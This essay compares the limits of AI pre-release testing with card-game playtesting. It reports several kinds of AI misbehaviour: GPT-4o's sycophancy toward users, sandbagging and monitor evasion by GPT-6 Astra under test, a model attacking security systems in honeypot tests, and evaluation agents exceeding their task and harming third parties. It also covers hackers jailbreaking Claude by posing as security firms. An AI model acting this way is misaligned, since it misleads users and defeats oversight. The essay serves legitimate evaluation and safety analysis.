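OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

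OpenAI published two explanations. The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update went through:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
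| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the checks required before release was designed to track sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Staff testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

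OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics over a vague objection from a few experts. It released the update, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combination caused harm, as can happen when two harmless cards are used in the same deck.

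The ratings also explain why the user trial was misleading. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. If a model has learned to win approval, a trial that measures approval will make it look good. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured approval more precisely, but it would still have measured approval. Because sycophancy was not rare, the mathematics of rare discoveries does little to explain why the testers missed it.

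OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days after release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company recognised the problem about three days after release and finished withdrawing the update after about five.

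OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. In its shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a blog post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison called that explanation "relatively thin" but found it notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

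OpenAI has since published test results on at least one of the neglected subjects. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports emotional reliance results for users under 18.

The update is the closest match in AI to a missed card, although sycophancy is a tendency rather than a capability, and some testers had sensed that something was wrong. Majors was in much the same position when he released Nadu knowing that he did not fully understand its new text. OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Card testers make a similar mistake when they try a card only in its intended role.

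### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

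The company had tested its models for such abilities, but it has not said which model the hackers used. The most relevant evaluations are probably those of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were released that May. An outside company, Irregular, gave both models 48 hacking puzzles on subjects such as websites, cryptography and networks. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Opus 4 also solved 22 of the 39 puzzles in Cybench, a separate set, according to The Stack. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) warned that models were approaching human-level hacking ability in some situations.

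So Anthropic knew that its models could do a good deal of this work. It is much harder to say whether the tests had predicted a campaign like this one. A score of 31 out of 48 does not show how many organisations a skilled group could break into. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the tests that developers publish, notes that Anthropic's safety policy tracked cyber abilities but set no formal threshold for treating them as dangerous.

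Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to grow, but that the speed of the change stood out. It had also had a warning in June from an earlier hacking operation, in which people still directed the work closely. If the September hackers used a model from May, Anthropic detected the campaign about four months after the model's release. If they used Opus 4.1, which came out in August, detection took about six weeks. In either case, the hackers must have worked out their approach before Anthropic noticed.

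The hackers got Claude's help by convincing it that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. That was a failure of the safeguards, which the puzzle scores did not measure. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims and the authorities where appropriate, and improved its classifiers for detecting malicious hacking. Claude's own errors also limited the damage. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

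Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases involved models weaker than the Fable and Mythos class. This may mean the stronger models' safeguards work, but Fable 5 had been public only since June, its June shutdown shortened that period further, and Mythos was available only to selected users. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish.

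### Old ciphers

Some discoveries after release harm nobody. In 1809 the headquarters of Napoleon's viceroy in Italy sent the French general Marmont a coded letter describing where French and allied troops were. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters had no published solution until September 2026, when the engineer Carter Church gave them to GPT-6 Astra.

Simple ciphers replace each letter with one symbol, and a codebreaker can solve them by counting symbols, since the most common one in an English text probably stands for E. Harder ciphers hide this pattern by giving common letters several symbols. Hiru News described a letter from the Thirty Years' War that had up to eight symbols for E. A specialist who worked on it with ordinary software thought that AI might "at some point" do the whole job.

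Church had only a blurry scan from a 1969 French military journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Astra read the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. It also wrote the programs it needed and compared the result with historical records. The model worked for about six hours. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) reports that Church published the full record on September 18, fifteen days after Astra's release. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution and marked the letter as solved.

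Other people were doing the same with Anthropic's models. By mid-October, Tomokiyo had told AFP that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

Researchers had tested the skill on earlier models. In June 2026, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues published a study of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted historical postcards, most of which used simple ciphers. They separated reading the postcard from breaking its code, and the models could solve some typical examples. Developers also test cryptography, and the evaluation of Claude 4 included 22 hacking puzzles on it. But such puzzles are designed to have solutions, and they do not require reading faded handwriting in old French.

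It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic tried their new models on unsolved historical ciphers before release. A system card that mentioned no such test would not settle this, because a company can run tests without publishing them. Either way, the discovery does not count as a miss, since nobody had to correct it. It does show how quickly the public can find a use for a new ability, because the model that solved the 217-year-old letter had been out for only about two weeks.

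A contributor to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had spent months trying to get other leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. Claude Fable 5.1 then solved one after being given a goal and some encouragement, including a suggestion to read about the hard math problems Fable had already solved. The new model was probably more capable than the others, but the encouragement may also have helped, and one success isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

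### How much testers leave undrawn

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what people can later draw out of it. The gap can grow after release as users write better prompts, connect the model to new tools, train it further or let it work for longer.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to compare such improvements. If a model trained with computing C does as well with a calculator as a model trained with computing C′ does without one, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. In one of their examples, a small model that could use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching the small model to use the tools took only about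 0.1% as much computing as its original training.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain of more than five. They relied on other people's published results, and many gains applied to only one kind of task, so an enhanced model was not five times better at everything. Developers have also long since built many of these techniques into their models. But the underlying problem has not gone away, as more recent measurements show:

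| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the agent, on one type of software flaw | 5% solved | 100% solved |
| Design of the agent, on a harder type of flaw | 24% solved | 76% solved |
| Five weeks of work on an agent using GPT-4o, on hacking puzzles | up to 40% solved | 92% solved |
| Twenty times as much text for the model to work with, on hacking tasks | tasks of about 2 hours | tasks of about 14 hours |

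Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, collected the results in the top three rows from earlier studies. They then ran a public contest in which AI agents competed against human teams on 20 hacking puzzles. They chose the difficulty so that their own earlier agent would solve about half, but four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. One team spent about 500 hours on its agent and another only 17, so a large effort was not always necessary. The prize money was $7,500.

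In a second, harder contest, the best agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles, while Petrov and Volkov's best agent solved five. They explained that their software was not designed to connect to other machines, which about two thirds of the puzzles required. A company that relied on a test like this would mistake the missing connection for a lack of hacking ability in its model.

The bottom row of the table comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about two hours of skilled human work to 14. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a limit below 30 million tokens.

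AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in computing, with no sign of a ceiling in some tests. If testing stops while the score is still rising, the result is only a minimum for what the model can do.

How much a model's score rises with more inference compute depends on the benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much higher compute limits than other testers typically use. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on a programming benchmark, where the usual limit was already high, and by about as little on a medical one. The FrontierMath result is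 based on only 12 problems, so a 12-point rise is equivalent to solving fewer than one and a half more problems.

These scores also slightly overstate the models' abilities, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. With this feedback, repeated attempts added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with nine without it. Someone who cannot recognise a correct answer will therefore get less out of a model than the test suggests. Hackers usually can, because an attack on a computer either works or fails, so the gains from repeated attempts are likely to matter more for hacking than for advice that can be checked only in a laboratory.

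Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens. For models of the past year, AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing rose by about 60% with the higher limit. A developer that tests every model with the same modest limit may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Testers cannot find everything that users will later find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, and that nobody knows how much effort is enough. It adds that a technique discovered later could reveal that a developer released a model with too few safeguards. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The right size for the buffer depends on what outsiders will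 invent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that even a small computing budget could substantially improve a hacking agent, and that refining its prompts worked better than repeating its attempts.

Later improvements also make it harder to decide what testers missed. Testers missed a dangerous result if users can get it with a prompt that could have been written before release. But if the result depends on a tool invented a year later, the model is more like Abuelo's Awakening, which became a problem only after a later set added something stronger to combine it with. Most cases will probably fall in between, because people invent new tools gradually.

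### Warnings that came in time

Tests before release do sometimes find important capabilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, still unreleased, had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels for hacking capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1, after more tests, that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

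OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. It had also tightened internal security, including for the stored copies of the model, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. An unresolved doubt was enough to make OpenAI act in August 2026, though it had not been enough sixteen months earlier with the GPT-4o update.

Most of the evidence that the warning was right comes from OpenAI's own further tests. If the safeguards hold, public use cannot show whether it was right, just as tournaments cannot show whether a banned card is safe. Milder predictions are easier to check, and OpenAI did so by comparing its simulated deployments with the behaviour of the released models.

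### Why nobody can calculate a miss rate for AI

Magic's miss rate per set was possible to estimate because one company publishes every ban with a date, and anyone can count the sets. AI has no equivalent. The cases above show how hard it would be to decide what belongs on such a list:

| Case | Present at release? | Forced a correction? | Unrecognised in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some testers had doubts |
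| Spying with Claude Code | Probably | Yes, in the safeguards | The ability was known, but the weakness in the safeguards may not have been |
| Historical ciphers | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Astra's hacking ability | Yes | Yes, before release | No |

Only the GPT-4o update nearly meets all three conditions, and even that judgement depends on what OpenAI chose to reveal about its testers. Wizards also chooses what to reveal about its testing, but it has to announce bans because players need to know which cards are legal. An AI developer can change a system prompt or classifier without telling anyone.

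Releases are hard to count too. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and users would have seen the same name, GPT-4o, before and after. Developers also test different things. The Future of Life Institute's comparison has detailed results in some places and "None" in others, and an ability that a company never tested cannot be compared with a prediction. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one test set-up unless it describes how the testers drew those abilities out.

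A withdrawal rate can barely be calculated, and only for a narrow group of updates. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since launch. If the sycophantic version was one of the five and the only one withdrawn, the rate was one in five. With so few updates, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 72%.

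## What the game record implies for AI evaluations, and where the comparison fails

Magic's testers are skilled and have months to work on each set, yet about half the Standard sets released between 2016 and 2025 contained a card that Wizards later banned. That rate doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on one company's cards and on how readily the company bans them. The reasons testers missed those cards are easier to apply. AI developers who test under the same conditions should expect to miss dangerous behaviour too, however skilled their staff.

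### What games and AI have in common

Magic's Standard format alone has billions of possible card combinations. A language model accepts any text a person can write, and may also have files, tools and a long conversation to work with. Testers in both fields can try only a tiny sample of the possibilities, so they need to choose it well.

Users also far outnumber testers, and many have good reasons to keep searching for exploitable abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks, warns that outsiders may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does. It sensibly makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, because the company doubts that outsiders will try much harder at that than its own staff. The comparison with games works best for abilities that outsiders explore more than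 the developer does, such as fraud.

AI developers make late changes too. They often train a model further after its main training run, and they can change its system prompt or classifiers after the last test. Card players and AI users also copy one another's discoveries. A winning deck list can spread in a day, and in Gray Swan's contest one person's template broke the defences of nine models.

A test that finds no exploitable capabilities is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and that evidence gets weaker as more people use the model. The differences between models and cards affect how often AI developers will miss an exploitable capability and how much damage it will do.

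### Why a ban is easier than a recall

When Wizards bans a printed card, players keep their copies, and the ban works because tournament judges enforce it. A developer has similar power over a closed model because the model runs only on computers the developer controls. OpenAI used that power to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days.

Open-weight models have no equivalent of the judges who enforce a ban list, because anyone can download a model, change it and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then cannot monitor users, ban them or take the model back, and that users can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers did not need to remove that training when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks. They just asked again a few times.

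The most capable models are closed, which limits the danger for a while. But on AISI's hacking tests, the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The median Standard ban took about a year. If defenders needed that long to deal with a new hacking ability, an open model with the same ability would probably come out before they were done. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

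Open models can also be very cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far in AISI's test.

When a model can't be recalled, a dangerous capability that evaluations missed does more harm, though evaluations are no more likely to miss it. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than one that can withdraw the model. Withholding the weights also has a downside, because open weights allow private use and some kinds of safety research, as AISI points out.

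### Discoveries that stay secret

A player has to show a broken deck to opponents to win anything with it, whereas a criminal who finds a way past an AI safeguard gains by keeping it secret. Exploits missed in AI evaluations can therefore last longer than those missed in card testing, and any public count of the AI exploits will be too low.

Developers of closed models can monitor activity on their own servers, as Wizards does on MTG Arena. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal training and tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is much faster than any ban, but someone has to decide in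 advance what counts as worrying. Wizards has an easier job, because a deck that wins too much shows up in the results even if no one suspected it.

Secrecy helps defenders in one way, because thousands of other people cannot copy a method that criminals do not share. Exploitable capabilities that evaluations miss will probably last longer but be used by fewer people.

### Harm is harder to measure than winning

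Wizards could see that Selesnya Offense won over 57% of its matches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses severe harm, including incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure such harm in a test, so developers measure something easier and estimate the harm from that.

For hacking, the easier measure is fairly close to the harm itself, because an attack either works or fails. During one test, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI then began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Biology is harder to test, since a convincing plan may fail in the laboratory. For large-scale manipulation, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Developers should expect more misses and false alarms the further a test is from the harm itself.

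Wizards does not rely on win rates alone, as its ban on Nadu showed. But when the company misjudges a deck, it can discover the mistake within weeks from thousands of new matches. Collecting similar data on weapons would be dangerous, because it would mean letting people use an AI model to try to build them.

### What an attack needs besides a model

A broken deck can win a tournament the day after somebody posts it, but a model's ability to help with biological weapons leads to an attack only if a user also has materials, practical skill and the intention to kill. Most capabilities that evaluations miss will therefore do less damage than the capabilities alone might suggest.

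The need for intent also reduces the public's advantage over testers. In the invented example, the test team made 5,000 attempts and the public made 500,000. If one public attempt in 10,000 came from someone seeking serious harm, such people would make only 50 attempts, a hundredth as many as the testers. A small team can make more attempts than the few people it most needs to worry about, which a card game's testers can never do.

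That comparison understates the risk for two reasons. People who break safeguards for fun or prizes may publish their methods, and criminals can copy them. A capable model can also supply some of the missing skill, which is the risk Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers. The protection is strongest for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI notes that fissile material is hard to get, and weakest for hacking, which needs little more than a computer.

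### Models that suspect a test

A card's text is the same during in-house testing and at the Pro Tour, but a language model may notice that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in use.

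The 96% does not show that this happened, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 48% of real tasks, a suspicion would only double the odds that it was in a test, which is a poor basis for behaving differently. At 1%, a suspicion would multiply the odds by 96, and the model could tell tests from real tasks quite well.

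A model could hide an ability from a capability test by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it does so by choice.

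One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations. Another is a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

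Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, though this is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Evaluation awareness increases the number of misses more than any other difference between cards and models. It also weakens the evidence from clean tests, because the rule of three assumes that a model behaves in use as it did in the trials. If that assumption is false, a million clean trials may be little better evidence than a thousand.

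### Tests that cause harm themselves

Unlike playtesting a broken card, evaluating an AI agent can harm people outside the test. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in a hacking evaluation had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its testing.

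OpenAI had a similar incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. So a dangerous ability can cause harm before release, while the developer is still trying to measure it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

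Developers can isolate a dangerous test from the internet, but this makes the test less realistic, so it may miss what an attacker could do. Dangerous tests also take longer to prepare, so developers probably run fewer of them, which makes them more likely to miss something.

### What the companies and the law require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that company's counterpart to the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. The three documents differ most on how much they leave to the company's judgement:

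| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change to a model | New risk analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Updated report if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds; lighter tests optional | Check after further training; full assessment if the gains could affect safety |
| Review by outsiders | Required in a few cases | Optional | Optional |
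| Safety margin | No fixed size since 2024 | "Appropriate", with no fixed size | Alerts meant to come before a model reaches a critical level |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI promises to update its risk report after a serious incident or further training if its earlier reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Every six months, it also considers updating the report for its most capable models, but it can skip that update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. This exception is generous because new models come out every few weeks.

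US federal law may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress that have not become law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

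### Retesting after late changes

Wizards changed both Nadu and Skullclamp after their last tests. The obvious remedy is to retest every final version, but none of the three company frameworks requires a full retest after every change. They generally rely on someone to judge whether a change matters, and Skullclamp's designers would have said that theirs did not.

The frameworks would probably not have caught the GPT-4o update either, because it mainly changed how the model treated people. They cover abilities that could cause mass harm, so excluding sycophancy may be reasonable. But a change in tone can also weaken a model's refusals, and a developer that measures only improvements in ability could miss that.

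Full retests take a lot of time. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of improvements to six, after finding that frequent assessments left too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. A reasonable compromise is to run quick automated tests on every version and save full retests for versions with new abilities or changes that nobody fully understands.

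OpenAI already tests new models against jailbreaks it has found before. Wizards learns from its mistakes in much the same way. After low-mana cards made Standard too fast, Klomparens and Klomparens wrote that designers now look more closely at one- and two-mana cards that opponents must answer immediately. Both methods should stop old problems from returning, but the next problem may look different.

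### Releasing in stages

Wizards released the set Amonkhet online a few days early, and two days of matches answered a question that months of testing had not. OpenAI similarly gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities before extending it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

A gradual release is useful because the developer can stop it after a few failures. Suppose a failure happens once in a million conversations and a model will eventually have ten million conversations a day. If the developer releases it to everyone and takes three days to recognise the problem, there will be about 30 failures. If only 1% of the conversations use the new model, there will be about one failure in ten days. But the developer will have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

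The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Amonkhet's first players wanted to win, as later players did. Defenders who test Astra can show how good it is at finding flaws, but they have little reason to develop the tricks a criminal would use. Users in the GPT-4o trial liked the fault, which was a further problem.

Google DeepMind's framework allows a model to go to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the company judges the risk acceptable. This makes sense for a small private trial, but a trial in which testers find no problems should not replace the full assessment before a wider release.

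### Outside testers with something to gain

Professional players refined the Nadu deck because a Pro Tour title was at stake. Bounties give AI testers a similar incentive, and those testers have found vulnerabilities that developers' own tests missed. Anthropic's ambitious goal for models that can automate AI research is for its own staff to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. A card publisher would meet a similar standard if its own testers were better than the players at finding overpowered decks.

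The overlap between the jailbreaks found by staff and by bounty participants is a better measure of whether staff succeeded than a comparison of totals, because a badly paid bounty might find almost nothing. Suppose staff find 12 jailbreaks, participants find 15, and six are the same. Staff have found six of the participants' 15, or 40%. If the two groups searched independently, staff probably found about 40% of all the jailbreaks, which suggests that there are about 30. The two groups together have found 21, so about nine remain.

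Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Here it would probably give too low a number, since both groups will find the easiest jailbreaks. Even so, developers could use it to estimate their catch rate, which nobody can work out from Magic's ban list.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that can automate AI research. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic wants reviewers whose income does not come entirely from AI companies. These are good rules for independence, but the reviewers mainly examine the company's reasoning and are not paid to break the model.

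The other two companies promise less. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, praises several improvements to the framework but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" ask outside experts for help. All three can do more than they promise, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their bounties.

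### Caution when nobody understands a result

Majors learned from Nadu to fall back on a version that people understand, and OpenAI has a similar rule. It has treated models such as Astra as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

This is probably the most valuable lesson from the game record, but it may become harder to apply. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test could no longer measure improvement in later models. OpenAI had to build a new version with more recent flaws, partly because it suspected that information about the old ones had reached the training data. As models reach the top score on more tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger for almost any new model. The rule would then always call for caution, without identifying which models need it most.

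Competition also makes caution harder for AI developers, because a rival can release a stronger model, whereas no rival can print a stronger card and put it into Standard. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI. Its current policy promises delays only in certain cases, such as when the company has a clear lead or its rivals have strong protections. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

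OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may judge the added risk to be lower if a comparable model with weaker protections is already public. This reasoning can be correct for each company, but if every developer follows it, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. Developers would then have known about the danger and accepted it, so it would not count as a miss.

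### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin is AI's counterpart to Wizards' pre-emptive bans in Historic. It has to cover both the ability a model gains before the next full test and the ability outsiders can add with better prompts and tools. In 2024, Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as extra computing. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the improvements they reviewed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. To allow for both, a developer would need a margin of about 20 times (4 × 5).

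Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold buffer. The company dropped it in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise number. That is a fair reason. Given the limits of Davidson and colleagues' estimates, 20 may also be too high. But without a number, outsiders cannot easily check whether the margin is big enough.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to keep a model from reaching a critical level between assessments without warning. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or change the thresholds. It can also move a threshold if it decides the model is still far from the critical level. This flexibility is useful, but a company under pressure to release a model could use it to explain away a warning.

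### Powers to correct a mistake quickly

Wizards of the Coast can make emergency bans, as it did with Memory Jar, but it announces most bans on scheduled dates. After its experience with Nadu, it decided to time its announcements around the qualifying season so that bans would disrupt fewer players. AI developers have no season to plan around, because an attack can come on any day.

The developer of a closed model can change a classifier within hours, and OpenAI has a team on call day and night to investigate new jailbreaks. OpenAI's framework also includes an incident response plan and a process for deciding which incidents it must report. Most of these documents lack a clear trigger, such as a number of confirmed attacks at which the company would withdraw a model. Wizards has no fixed trigger for bans either, but outsiders can see the win rates and complain.

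A regulator with the power to block models, as the three US bills propose, could act when a company hesitates, but it could also act too soon. The sudden shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off defenders along with attackers. A regulator can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded, so it would have to block those models before release.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

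Forecasts made before a release are free of hindsight, like Sam Stoddard's published test decks. AI developers could publish such forecasts for each model, such as a 10% chance that someone will find a universal jailbreak within 90 days.

The Brier score, a standard way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the company gives a 10% chance for each of ten models, and people find universal jailbreaks in three of them. The forecasts for those three score 0.81 each and the other seven score 0.01 each, for an average of 0.25. The company would have got the same score by saying 50% every time. At one release every ten weeks, collecting ten results would take about two years.

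Nobody can check forecasts against failures that criminals keep secret, so good results might partly reflect poor detection. Forecasts of particular weaknesses could also help attackers, though a company could give them to a regulator first and publish them later.

Current frameworks come close to this idea without requiring it. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its progress on them, and its later risk reports must review certain earlier decisions. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model might no longer hold. Neither practice gives outsiders probabilities to compare with events. OpenAI's simulated deployments produced numerical predictions that it could check, so such predictions are possible for at least some kinds of failure.

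### What caution costs, and what testing is worth

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

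Restricting access to a model's cyber tools also affects defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some work to protect themselves against AI-assisted attacks. If attackers get similar abilities from another model, too much caution could leave systems less secure. Google DeepMind makes a related argument in its framework, that very high security for models with hacking abilities is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

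Pre-release tests still appear worthwhile, even though the ban lists show that users find problems after release. The most frequent failures are the most likely to show up in testing, so those left for the public are usually rarer. The tests of Astra also found a serious hacking ability early enough for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and limit access. Without them, the ability might have been discovered through an attack.

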